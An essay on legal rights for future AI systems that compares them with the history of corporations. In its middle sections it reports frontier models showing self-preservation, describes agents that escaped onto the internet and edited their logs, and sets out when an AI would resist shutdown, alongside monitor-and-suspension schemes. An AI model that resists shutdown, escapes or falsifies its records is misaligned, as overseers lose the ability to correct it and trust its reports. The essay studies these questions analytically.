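War also destroys resources. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from war and humans 4%. Peace would still be possible, but only if the AI ended up with at least 76%. As AI becomes more capable, the argument therefore stops supporting an equal share for humans before it stops supporting peace. It fails altogether if the AI is almost certain to win and would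 destroy almost nothing by fighting.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could ensure an AI would lose a lot by attacking them. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which an AI would probably need more than people do. These defences depend on capability too, since a more capable AI might disable them before attacking. A very reliable off switch would also make a first strike more attractive to humans, giving the AI more reason to fear one.

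### If the AI no longer needs human trade

The case for peace through trade requires humans to have something to sell. They could sell land or minerals for a while, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, trade would continue only if the AI wanted human labour.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic principle of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An accountant named Betty takes an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her even though she is slower. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for work it values more.

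This reply can hold even if AI becomes better than humans at everything, but that depends on which resource the AI is short of. If chips are scarce, hiring people frees some chips for other work, because people do not need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, people use up what the AI needs, and it would do better to seize the power supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. It might, but humans would be relying on it to do so before it decided that they used too much electricity.

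Trade can also continue at prices too low to live on. Alice would pay at most $500 for her tax return, and at most about $17 if she learned to do it in one minute. Humans can therefore charge more when progress in AI makes the AI's time more valuable, but less when the AI gets faster at the jobs humans sell. Salib and Goldstein mention that the law could forbid AIs from improving at tasks that humans still do better. They recognise that people would then lose some benefits of trade, and that workers might not be able to retrain as quickly as AI advanced.

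### If the AI gains power lawfully

Private-law rights could give an AI the means to win a later war. It could trade peacefully, grow rich, and buy computing power or weapons until it had nothing to fear from humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such a war would be worse than an early one, which humans might have won. They reply that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. This reply assumes that war is the default. If humans and AIs could have left each other alone, the rights might create a new danger.

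Humans could also lose power without any attack. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI entities own 10%. If AI wealth grows by 20% a year and human wealth by 3%, AI entities will own more than half within fifteen years. Human wealth will have grown by over 50% in the same period, without anyone breaking a contract. In the game, this is not a loss for humans, because each player's payoff depends on its own total, not its share. But the owners of most of an economy decide where to invest and whom to employ, and governments pay attention to them. Hoel and Aguirre's account of how companies gained political rights gives some reason to take this risk seriously.

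Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to log how they use computing power and share copies of their weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. These duties also depend on capability, because a regulator has to understand the records well enough to spot a breach.

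Even a perfectly enforced ban on buying influence would have gaps, because people whose jobs depended on an AI entity could lobby for it on their own initiative, as workers and towns already do for large employers. A government could tax AI wealth instead, but in the example above it would have to take about 85% of growth to hold the AI share at 10%. A tax that heavy might remove much of the AI's reason to trade.

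As a last resort, humans could withdraw these rights. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to do so if an AI tried to seize power and failed. But power might shift gradually, without any such attempt, and by the time the shift became obvious, many people's savings and wages could depend on AI entities.

AI entities also have less reason to trust rights that a legislature can withdraw. The legislature could reduce this problem by stating in advance what conduct would forfeit those rights. It could also cap the share of an industry that AI entities may own, and set the cap before any of them opens an account, while humans still hold nearly all the wealth and all the votes.

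## Third position: guardians and hearings for AI systems with interests of their own

A legislature could not withdraw an AI system's rights so freely if the system had interests that mattered for their own sake. Schwitzgebel and Garza made an early version of this argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They wrote that people would owe an artificial being consideration similar to what they owe humans if it differed from humans in no morally relevant way, and that having created it would not appreciably reduce what they owed. Sunstein argues in *Who Has Rights?* that the difference that matters is the capacity for emotions such as joy and distress.

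Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, have worked out in detail the institutions this position would require. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds an AI system that qualifies for rights. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

### Created by law or recognised by law

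A company exists because a state registers it. The state decides which rights the company has and can dissolve it, and a court can sometimes disregard the company and pursue the people behind it. A human being exists before the state recognises them, usually with a birth certificate. International lawyers call this recognition legal identity. It gives access to rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery, and a state can almost never cancel it.

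For this reason, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, which Alexander and Simon wrote with the lawyer Frédéric Pinard, rejects the idea that a legislature could register an AI system as a company now and move it up to human-type status later if evidence of feeling emerged. The company would only be a legal structure around the system, much as a river's legal personality consists of human guardians with duties towards the river. Either could outlast the other, for example if a court dissolved the company or an engineer deleted the system.

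Children are a closer model. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, point out that the law could treat AI systems like minors or incapacitated adults, who are persons but need guardians to act for them. Unlike a company, such a system would be protected for its own sake but could not sign a contract or sue on its own.

A legislature could protect some AI systems without making them persons, as cruelty laws do for animals. Alexander, Simon and Pinard prefer full recognition for a small class of future human-like systems, because they think the law would otherwise contradict itself. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it money, but an object cannot marry or inherit. This argument depends on how humans come to treat the machine, so it is weaker for an AI that nobody befriends, even if that AI can suffer.

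### Why a right to exist could allow an off switch

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the *Guardian* that frontier models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, a reply from Alexander and Simon's research group, argues that governments limit rights all the time. The law lets them jail people, for example, if the process is fair.

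In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon turn this reply into a legal argument. The problem arises only for an AI with human-type status. They assume such an AI would have a right to "continuity of existence", their counterpart to the human right to life. This right would protect it from permanent deletion and let it remain a single individual over time.

They then distinguish deletion from suspension. An engineer who saves a system's weights and its state, meaning its memory and whatever it was doing, can later restart it from the same point. Deletion would violate continuity of existence. Suspension would take away only liberty, which the law already restricts through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment. Suspension is milder than any of these in one respect, because a suspended system, unlike a detained person, experiences nothing.

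Alexander and Simon go too far when they add that the system gives up no future opportunities. After three years, its customers might have left and its skills might be out of date. This doesn't undermine their argument, which only requires the loss to be far smaller than deletion.

A court would next balance the system's rights against the human right to safety. In much of human rights law, a government that restricts a right must have a legitimate aim and choose the least restrictive means of achieving it. If pausing the system would protect the public as well as deleting it would, the government would have to choose the pause.

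American courts use a related test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is owed. Judges weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake that further safeguards would prevent, and the government's needs, including its costs. In that case, officials had stopped a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this, partly because he could recover the missed payments if he won later. By the same reasoning, officials could suspend an AI before its hearing, since restarting it would undo most of the harm, but they would have to hold the hearing before deleting it.

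*Mathews* governs administrative decisions, and criminal cases require more procedural protection. For an AI facing deletion as punishment for serious harm, Alexander and Simon would require a trial with a higher burden of proof and apply the same standards as for the death penalty.

### A suspension from start to finish

Suppose a state has recognised an AI system as a person, and the system orders medicines for a hospital group. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, it starts collecting passwords for other hospitals' pharmacy systems.

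Under Alexander and Simon's scheme, a trusted AI without personhood watches for such signs. If it finds them, it immediately suspends the system and stores its weights and state. Their candidate for this role is Scientist AI, a design Bengio helped develop. But Scientist AI is supposed to be safe partly because it has few ways to act on the world, and the ability to disable other AIs is a considerable power.

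A government agency must now give notice, but the suspended system cannot read it, so the agency sends it to the system's designated agent. This is a human or a specialised AI that the system chose in advance and the government listed in a database. If the system chose no agent, the review committee appoints one. The notice should describe the suspected danger and the evidence, which here is the record of the passwords.

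Alexander and Simon set no deadline for the hearing. An American judge must generally review the grounds for a warrantless arrest within 48 hours, and many states limit an emergency psychiatric hold to about 72 hours. A legislature might choose 72 hours for this hearing as well. It should write the limit into the statute, because a suspended system does not complain and officials would have little reason to hurry.

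A board of humans and AI persons then hears the case. The designated agent might argue that a manager told the system to find scarce medicines wherever it could, and that the passwords were in a shared directory. The system could take part from a closed virtual environment if engineers are confident that it cannot escape. The board could adopt the "clear and convincing" evidence standard that American courts require for psychiatric commitment. The board gives reasons for restoring the system or keeping it suspended, and the designated agent may appeal.

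If the suspension continues, the board reviews it at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months. Alexander and Simon suggest requiring the government to justify each extension and check whether new techniques could correct the fault. Without these reviews, a suspension could last forever, which would amount to deletion.

Even an accurate monitor would make many mistakes. If 100 of a million AI persons were dangerous, a monitor that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would suspend about 1,100 systems, of which about 1,000 would be harmless. Hearings would matter a great deal to those systems. But delaying suspensions until after the hearings would leave the 99 dangerous ones running in the meantime. Alexander and Simon recognise that suspending a system for what it might do may be the most controversial part of their plan. They cite American laws that keep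 some sex offenders confined after their sentences because they are predicted to be dangerous.

### Would rights make AI harder to control?

If the law lets officials suspend an AI immediately, Bengio's worry applies later, when a government that cannot justify extending the suspension must switch the system back on. Alexander and Simon accept that some risk would remain.

Shutdown is only one way of controlling AI, and Schwitzgebel warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protection would also hamper testing, confinement and involuntary modification. Retraining may be the hardest control to reconcile with rights, because it might change who an AI person is. Alexander and Simon would allow it as a kind of compulsory treatment, under the closest court scrutiny.

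They also argue that rights could make AI systems more willing to accept being shut down. Suppose a system values continuing to run at 100 and deletion at 0, and has a 50% chance of resisting shutdown successfully, so resistance is worth 50. If shutdown means deletion, accepting it is worth 0, and the system resists. If shutdown is instead a pause with an 80% chance of a restart, and the system values a restart at 90, accepting is worth 72 and the system complies. It would resist again if the chance of a restart fell below about 56%.

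A system with dangerous goals would expect the board to keep it suspended or retrain it, so the guarantee is least likely to win cooperation from the systems that people most need to stop. Alexander and Simon's own criteria for personhood include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises, so a system that nobody could align would probably have no right to a hearing. People could then legally switch it off, but it would have no legal guarantee to encourage it to cooperate.

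Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks an AI's belief that it has rights would itself be dangerous. *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026) describes an incident in which developers told roughly 1,200 agents to maximise their score on a benchmark. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. Suleyman asks readers to imagine agents that also thought humans had unfairly imprisoned them.

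The incident is weak evidence for that fear, since the agents could escape without any belief about rights. It is better evidence against parts of the hearing scheme, because Alexander and Simon want AI persons to promise to report themselves if they notice dangerous goals developing, and agents that falsify logs are unlikely to report themselves. The board would also need records that the system could not alter.

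Suleyman also questions the evidence that AI systems have interests. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. Suleyman argues that when Claude expresses uncertainty about its status, it is repeating its training. He also thinks consciousness is very likely biological, because it probably evolved to help living things survive.

The point about training is strong, but it applies equally to denials. In an earlier essay, which Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman urged developers to build AI that does not claim to have feelings. If they built it that way, a model's silence about feelings would be no more informative than Claude's uncertainty.

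Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would reconsider his position if evidence of AI consciousness emerged, but thinks building a conscious AI would be reckless. Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026) reports that he also wants developers to disclose any such evidence to the public immediately. Someone would then have to judge the evidence they disclosed.

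### A committee to assess the evidence

Britain has a modest model in its Animal Sentience Committee, created by the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The committee reports on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to the effects of their policies on animal welfare, and a minister must respond in Parliament within three months. A minister appoints the committee's members, and it cannot veto a policy or decide a case about a particular animal.

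A similar committee for AI would be cheap to set up and would not restrict shutdown, so people who oppose AI rights could support it. Its scientific task would be harder. The British committee can take sentience as given because the 2022 Act lists the animals it covers: vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. An AI committee would first have to ask whether a system feels anything. A model's statements about itself may only reflect its training, so the committee would need to study training records and the model's internal workings. Developers control both, so the law would have to give the committee access. Because estimates of the chance of AI consciousness vary widely, the committee should publish a range of probabilities and its reasons instead of a yes or no.

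A separate body would have to turn those findings into legal status. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest, a former US federal judge, expects judges to face the question of whether AI systems should have that status. Novelli and colleagues think courts are unlikely to recognise AI persons without legislation. A legislature could set the criteria and leave courts to apply them to particular systems with the committee's advice. Guardians should have no part in that decision, because they would gain work from each system recognised as a person.

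### Could a guardian be independent?

Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 in 2026. According to Suleyman, the company interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog after its answers included a request to keep sharing its reflections. Whether or not the model had real preferences, the same company trained it, asked the questions, interpreted the answers and chose the remedy.

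An outside guardian would solve only part of this problem. Alexander and Simon would let each AI person choose its own agent, but a developer could train a system to prefer an agent friendly to the developer. A court could appoint the guardian instead, as family courts do when a child's interests may conflict with the parents'. A levy on all developers could pay the guardian, and only the court should be able to dismiss them. The guardian would still need technical staff and a right to inspect the system, or they would have to rely on the developer's engineers to explain what their client wanted.

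The developer will not always be the guardian's opponent. In the hospital case, it may be losing income while the system is suspended and want a restart as much as the system does. It might offer to pay for the system's lawyers and present its commercial interest as a question of rights, which is close to what Hoel and Aguirre fear. If the system were obsolete and costly to store, the developer might prefer to delete it. The guardian has to be able to refuse the developer's help in the first case and oppose deletion in the second.

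Storage cannot depend on the developer alone either. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This suggests that a large developer can afford storage, but a suspended AI person would also need its state preserved, and it might outlast the company. A public archive could hold both the weights and the state, with each developer paying a deposit before releasing a system that might qualify.

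### Hearings for a million copies

Alexander and Simon avoid part of the copying problem by requiring a lasting identity, which they do not find in the many overlapping instances of a language model. A robot would be easier to recognise as one individual if all its thinking happened on its own hardware and nobody could back it up, but a manufacturer could still build a million of them.

If those robots shared a dangerous fault, the monitor might suspend them all in one night. A board that sat for 1,500 hours a year and gave each robot an hour would need 667 years to hear every case. It could instead hold one hearing on the shared fault, and hear individual cases only where an agent showed that a robot differed in an important way. If one robot in a hundred qualified, seven boards could finish within a year. But robots that had learned to avoid the fault could stay suspended without a hearing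 of their own if their agents, with thousands of clients each, had not noticed.

The number of AI persons would also affect how a court balances rights. Schwitzgebel worries that the interests of thousands of AI persons could outweigh those of hundreds of humans. Counting every copy fully would let a developer strengthen its side of a case by making more copies, but counting all copies as one would be unjust if each could suffer separately. A legislature could avoid that choice by controlling copying, requiring anyone who wants to create another AI person to show first that a guardian and a place on the board's calendar are available for it.

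## How the corporation acquired its institutions

Legislatures seldom set up supporting institutions before they created companies. Those institutions accumulated over more than three hundred years, many in response to a particular fraud, crash or grievance. This history matters here because all three positions use the company as a model or a warning.

### Charters and private armies

Kuran (2005), in *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law*, describes how monasteries, guilds, burial clubs and charities in early medieval Europe declared themselves corporations when western rulers were too weak to enforce contracts. These early corporations had little to do with business. They could own property, choose representatives and outlive their members. Roman jurists had wanted only the state to be able to grant incorporation, because they saw that the same powers would help discontented groups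 to organise. Later monarchs and parliaments took the Roman view, and for centuries a business needed a charter to become a corporation.

The Dutch East India Company, which Argentina's president Javier Milei and Yuval Noah Harari argued about in 2026, shows how much power a charter could give a company. Dutch merchants had been sending rival fleets to Asia, which raised the price of spices there and lowered it at home. In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, merged the rivals into one company and gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also let the company build forts, keep soldiers, appoint judges and make treaties with Asian rulers.

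The company used these powers for conquest. In 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded the Banda Islands, then the world's main source of nutmeg, because the islanders kept selling to other buyers. Coen's forces killed, enslaved, starved or drove out most of a population of perhaps 15,000. The survivors had no independent court to turn to. The company ran the courts in its own settlements, and the States General, which supervised it, wanted its ships and guns for the war against Spain.

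The company changed its form partly to suit its investors, who had more influence than the islanders. Early trading ventures dissolved after each voyage and divided the cargo, which made little sense for a business with forts and a permanent fleet. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) dates the Dutch company's perpetual existence to 1623. Shareholders gave up the right to withdraw their money but could sell their shares. England's East India Company copied the arrangement.

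### Which creditors can take which assets

If anyone can buy shares in a company, some shareholders will go bankrupt, and their creditors may try to seize the company's ships. Entity shielding prevents an owner's personal creditors from taking the company's assets. Limited liability, conversely, protects an owner's personal assets, such as a house, from the company's creditors. Hansmann and colleagues argue that historians have focused too much on limited liability, because firms have prospered without it but hardly any significant modern enterprise has lacked entity shielding.

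Their example is a medieval merchant with businesses in several cities. Suppose the merchant owns only a cloth business in Florence, with assets of 1,000 florins and debts of 600, and a trading house in Bruges, with assets of 200 florins and debts of 1,400. The Bruges house then fails.

| Rule | Florence creditors (claims of 600) | Bruges creditors (claims of 1,400) | Merchant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
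| No separation | 360 | 840 | 0 |
| Entity shielding | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Entity shielding and limited liability | 600 | 200 | 400 |

If the assets are not separated, a court pools all 1,200 florins and pays each creditor 60% of what they are owed. Entity shielding gives the Florence creditors first claim on the Florence assets, and the Bruges creditors can claim whatever is left. If the merchant also has limited liability, the Bruges creditors can take only the assets in Bruges.

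Entity shielding moves 240 of the 1,200 florins from one group of creditors to another without increasing the total, and the Bruges creditors would have the same priority if Florence failed instead. It helps because creditors need less information. A wool supplier in Florence can inspect the cloth business in person, without having to find out how trade is going in Bruges, and can therefore offer cheaper credit.

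Modern companies have a stronger version of this protection, under which the owner's other creditors cannot force a sale at all. Suppose selling the cloth business's looms and stock separately would raise only 700 florins. A forced sale would pay the Florence creditors 600 and leave 100 for those in Bruges. If the Bruges creditors can take only the merchant's shares, they can sell them for up to 400 to a buyer who will keep the looms running. Shareholders in such a company don't need to worry about a new co-owner's debts, which is why Hansmann and colleagues think freely tradable shares have always depended on this protection.

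Owners could not create entity shielding by contract. Each owner would need a waiver of claims on the firm's assets from every personal creditor, and would pay for it through more expensive personal credit, while all the co-owners shared the benefit. Some owners would skip the waivers, and their partners would struggle to detect this. The law therefore has to bind creditors who never agreed. Limited liability is easier to arrange privately, because a firm can write it into its own contracts. Many English companies printed "limited" on their letterheads before any statute authorized them to.

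Separate pools of assets also make cheating easier. A merchant could show 500 florins to lenders in Florence, move the money to Bruges and borrow against it again. *Evolution of Organizations*, an earlier draft by the same three scholars, states that for the separation to work in practice, creditors and owners must be able to tell a firm's assets from its owners' assets and enforce the division. This requires a court with the power to freeze a failed business, value its property and rank the claims on it.

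English courts long lacked that power and paid whichever creditor sued first. Parliament began to build a bankruptcy system in 1542 and improved it slowly. Courts did not announce until 1683, in *Craven v Knight*, that a partnership's creditors had first claim on the partnership's assets. Hansmann and colleagues think the rule probably could not have come earlier, because nobody could have administered it.

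### Britain registers companies, then limits liability

Parliament issued only ten charters between 1630 and 1680. Later it favoured businesses such as canals, whose assets a dishonest director could not easily carry off, and it usually turned manufacturers down. Merchants and their lawyers obtained most of the features of a corporation without a charter by forming partnerships with many members and putting the company's property in the hands of trustees. The trustees of these unincorporated companies could sue in their own names, whereas an ordinary partnership had to sue in the name of every partner, which was unworkable if the partners changed each week. By the late seventeenth century, a trustee's personal creditors could not seize the company's property.

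The Bubble Act of 1720 forbade unincorporated companies to sell shares. Parliament passed it in June, before South Sea Company shares crashed that autumn, though people often take it for a response to the crash. The South Sea Company stood to gain from the ban, since new companies were competing with it for investors' money. Hansmann and colleagues found only one attempt to enforce the Act in the eighteenth century, in 1726. More than a thousand unincorporated companies operated anyway, some with thousands of members, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1825.

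Repeal did nothing to help the public tell a sound company from a fraud. In the 1830s swindlers opened insurance companies with impressive offices and no real capital, collected premiums and disappeared. After a committee under William Gladstone investigated, Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act 1844, which created a registrar of companies and let promoters form a corporation by registering it, without asking Parliament. Any partnership with more than twenty-five members or with transferable shares had to register. Companies had to name their directors and shareholders and file a balance sheet. Customers and lenders could now look up the people behind a company, who were still personally liable for its debts.

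Limited liability came eleven years later. Its supporters said that no sensible saver would put £50 into a business if it could cost them their home. Opponents replied that owners would keep the profits and leave the losses to creditors. Their fear had some precedent. In 1310 Siena, then Europe's leading banking centre, made each partner in a firm liable for only a share of its debts. Lenders took their money elsewhere, and by the time Siena repealed the law in 1342, Florence had become the leading centre. The Limited Liability Act 1855 let registered companies choose limited liability and required those that did to put "limited" in their names as a warning.

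Parliament then loosened the safeguards. An Act of 1856 cut the minimum number of members to seven. It also made audits and the filing of balance sheets optional by moving them into model rules that a company could decline. The Companies Act 1862 combined company law into a single code, including the procedure for winding up a company that could not pay its debts.

*Salomon v Salomon* (1897) tested how far this separation went. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, turned his business into a company in 1892. The Act required seven members, so Salomon took 20,001 shares, and his wife and five children took one each. In part payment for the business, the company gave him £10,000 of debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets. The company failed the next year. The secured debt used up what was left, and trade creditors with claims of about £7,700 got nothing. The liquidator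 argued that the company was only Salomon under another name. The House of Lords held that a properly registered company is a separate person, however few shares the other members hold. Lord Macnaghten added that the creditors had full notice that they were dealing with a company. The public register was therefore part of the court's reason for leaving them with the loss.

Hansmann and colleagues regard single-owner firms as one of the hardest problems in this area of law, because a sole owner has no partner to object when they move assets in or out of the firm for private advantage. In a firm with many owners, the owners watch each other, since such transfers usually come at the others' expense.

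### The City of Glasgow Bank

Banks could adopt limited liability from 1858, but most did not want it, because depositors felt safer when rich shareholders were personally liable for the bank's debts. The City of Glasgow Bank had unlimited liability and the third-largest branch network in the United Kingdom. In June 1878 its balance sheet showed assets exceeding liabilities by about £1.5 million and its directors announced a healthy dividend, but the bank closed that October.

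According to Upton's *Lessons from bank crashes*, Alexander McGrigor, a Glasgow solicitor, led the investigation that exposed the balance sheet as a fraud. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* (Button, Knott and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Bank of England, reports that four borrowers, some of them close to the directors, accounted for three quarters of the bank's loans. The bank had recorded their collateral at values that the borrowers seem to have supplied. Liabilities exceeded assets by £5.2 million.

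Depositors lost nothing, because the law made the bank's 1,819 shareholders pay. The liquidators first demanded £500 for each share, more than four times what a teacher earned in a year. Only a third of shareholders could pay that in full, so in April 1879 the liquidators demanded another £2,250 for each share from those who still had money. Someone with a single share could owe more than twenty-two years of a teacher's pay.

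The number of people this ruined is less certain than the size of the calls. Acheson and Turner (2008), in *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, write that the vast majority of shareholders went bankrupt. Archiseek's *1879*, a page on an architecture website, puts the number who remained solvent at 254. Out of 1,819 shareholders, that would leave 1,565 ruined, but the University of Glasgow archives count only 1,200 shareholders, which would lower the number to 946. Ownership records show that few shareholders had low-paid occupations, as Button and colleagues note from Acheson and Turner's work, although newspapers portrayed the victims as small savers.

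The damage also spread to the Caledonian Bank, a small lender in the north of Scotland that had done nothing wrong. It had accepted £400 of City of Glasgow shares as security for a loan to a whisky distillery and had become their registered owner, which exposed it to the calls. Its own shareholders began to sell, and the liquidators forced it to stop trading so that its shares could not pass to poorer buyers. The Caledonian eventually owed only £11,000, but the closure cost it a further £62,970.

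Parliament responded with the Companies Act 1879, which introduced reserve liability. Under this rule, a shareholder in a failed bank owed at most a fixed multiple of the original investment. In 1869 there had been 89 British banks with unlimited liability. By 1889 there were two, and 77 had adopted reserve liability. The Act also required banks to have outsiders audit their accounts, which many had started to do voluntarily to calm their shareholders.

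*The case for tiered liability* describes proposals to hold insiders, who had information and power over decisions, to a heavier liability than outside investors. Parliament rejected the proposals and moved towards limited liability for everyone. Seven of the bank's officers were prosecuted and went to prison, two for eighteen months and five for eight months, but this did not repay any of the shareholders.

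### Accountants and company lawyers

A register is only as reliable as the information in it, and an audit depends on the auditor's skill and willingness to challenge directors. Under the 1844 Act, many auditors were ordinary shareholders with no training, and directors could evade their questions. The system needed a source of people who could do the work properly.

Accountants first organised around insolvency work. Scottish courts used them to manage bankrupt estates, and when merchants proposed to change the bankruptcy laws, Edinburgh's accountants formed a society to defend that work. It received a royal charter in 1854, and Glasgow's accountants received theirs the following year. The title "chartered accountant" dates from this period. In England, the winding-up rules in an 1862 Act brought accountants so much business that some called it the accountants' friend. In 1875 a judge complained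 that Parliament had handed bankruptcies over to an ignorant set of men. Five rival bodies merged into the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales in 1880, two years after the Glasgow failure. The institute set entrance examinations and could expel members.

Courts then decided what duties auditors had, and to whom. In 1895, the Court of Appeal made an auditor of the London and General Bank repay a dividend that the bank should never have declared. The auditor had warned the directors that the bank's loans were doubtful but had only hinted at this to the shareholders. A year later, in the *Kingston Cotton Mill* case, the same court excused auditors who had trusted a manager's inflated stock figures. One judge wrote that an auditor is a watchdog, not a bloodhound. Parliament extended compulsory audits to every registered company in 1900 but did not require auditors to be professionally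 qualified until the late 1940s.

Lawyers already had a professional body, the Law Society, which received its first charter in 1831, and solicitors had to pass examinations from 1836. Company work became a speciality as railways and then registered companies needed constitutions, prospectuses and share issues. Francis Palmer's *Company Precedents* (1877) gave any solicitor model documents to copy. In New York, leading lawyers founded a bar association in 1870, partly out of disgust at judges whom railway speculators had bought. By the early 1900s, large firms there were recruiting graduates straight from law school and training them in corporate work.

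Both professions arose because companies and courts needed the work done, not because a statute created them. Practitioners organised to win the work and keep others out, and legislators later gave them official duties. This process took about fifty years in Britain. It also left auditors with a weakness that persists, because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them.

### The American sequence

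American states at first created companies by special charter, which required a separate act of the legislature for each one. Legislators could sell these charters, and critics objected that well-connected people were buying privileges that others could not get. New York partly solved this problem in 1811, when trade restrictions had cut off British goods and the state wanted factories. It let five or more people form a manufacturing company by filing a certificate with the secretary of state. The law capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its life at twenty years, and it limited what shareholders owed if the company failed. Other states gradually adopted general incorporation laws of their own.

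New Hampshire rewrote Dartmouth College's 1769 charter to bring the college under public control. In *Dartmouth College v Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution barred the state from impairing. Justice Joseph Story noted that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, and states began to write that reservation into their charters and company laws. Legislators who want to be able to withdraw private-law rights from AI entities would be wise to reserve that power when they first grant the rights.

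Regulation of what companies did came much later. By the 1870s many farmers had only one railway within reach, and it often charged them more for a short journey than it charged others for a longer one on a route with competition. States tried to control the rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate traffic between states. The next year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the country's first federal regulatory commission, to keep rates "reasonable and just". In 1897 the Supreme Court decided that the statute gave the commission no power to set rates. Congress did not grant that power until 1906, so for most of its first two decades the commission could do little about the farmers' grievance.

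In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company could itself be guilty of a crime. An assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner. The railway argued that a corporation could not commit a crime and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction because the company had given the manager authority over rates and had profited from how he used it. The company was fined $108,000 and the manager $6,000.

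Federal law on selling shares followed the crash of 1929, after which American share prices lost nearly nine tenths of their value in three years. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies register new share issues and publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies whose shares already traded on an exchange and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce both laws. Britain had required companies to publish accounts ninety years earlier, but then dropped the requirement for half a century.

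### Did business need the corporation?

If the corporate form was essential to growth, denying it to a new kind of economic actor could do economic harm. Timur Kuran has made the best-known case that its absence from classical Islamic law did lasting damage. The law recognised only natural persons, and a partnership ended whenever one partner died or withdrew, which discouraged large and long-lived ventures. Services that had to last, such as schools and hospitals, usually depended on the *waqf*, a charitable trust whose rules left little room for adaptation. Kuran argues that early jurists feared corporations would encourage factions, and that later merchants were too weak to change the law. He rejects explanations based on Islamic fatalism or traditionalism.

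The founders of the Ottoman steamship company Şirket-i Hayriye set it up in 1851 with 2,000 tradable shares but without legal personality. Because it had no entity shielding, the creditors of a single shareholder could in principle force it to liquidate. Few would have dared, because the sultan was its largest shareholder, but other companies could not count on such a patron. Foreigners and minorities under foreign protection founded 43 of the 46 companies that Kuran reviews from the following half-century. The pattern changed after the Ottoman parliament passed a law of corporations in 1908. A list of 58 companies from 1908 to 1920 includes 28 corporations founded entirely by Muslims.

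Kuran reports that the number of non-profit associations founded in Istanbul rose from 36 in the decade before 1908 to 438 in the decade after. The timing suggests that company law contributed, but the Young Turk revolution also restored the constitution and loosened political controls in 1908. The increase may therefore reflect new political freedom as much as company law.

Ağır and Artunç (2021), in *Set and forget?*, put more weight on politics. Non-Muslim merchants with foreign protection could already use foreign law, so they had little reason to demand better Ottoman law. The Muslim business class that the Turkish state later fostered depended too much on official favour to press for wider access. A MERIP review of Kuran's book on the same theme, *The Long Divergence* (2011), found its generalisations about Islamic law largely essentialist, but urged readers not to dismiss the book.

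Timothy Guinnane, Ron Harris, Naomi Lamoreaux and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal challenged the broader assumption in 2007. They compared Britain, France, Germany and the United States and found that businesses often did not choose the corporation when they had a good alternative. Germany introduced a simpler private limited company, the GmbH, in 1892, and many small and medium-sized firms adopted it. Hansmann and colleagues note that in England, too, the partnership remained the dominant form of jointly owned firm until the end of the nineteenth century, decades after anyone could register a company.

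Partnerships were easy to dissolve, which Kuran regards as a handicap but which may even have benefited them. *Partnership as Experimentation*, by Artunç and Guinnane, argues that easy dissolution helps people who don't yet know whether they work well together. Their model predicts many early break-ups, as poorly matched partners separate and look for better matches, and data on more than 12,000 firms established in Egypt between 1910 and 1949 fit that prediction. Some partnerships in the region also grew very large. *Partnerships to Joint-Stock Companies*, a 2025 conference paper, follows Beirut firms that built up capital in silk and cotton and became joint-stock companies with interests from Liverpool to Rio de Janeiro.

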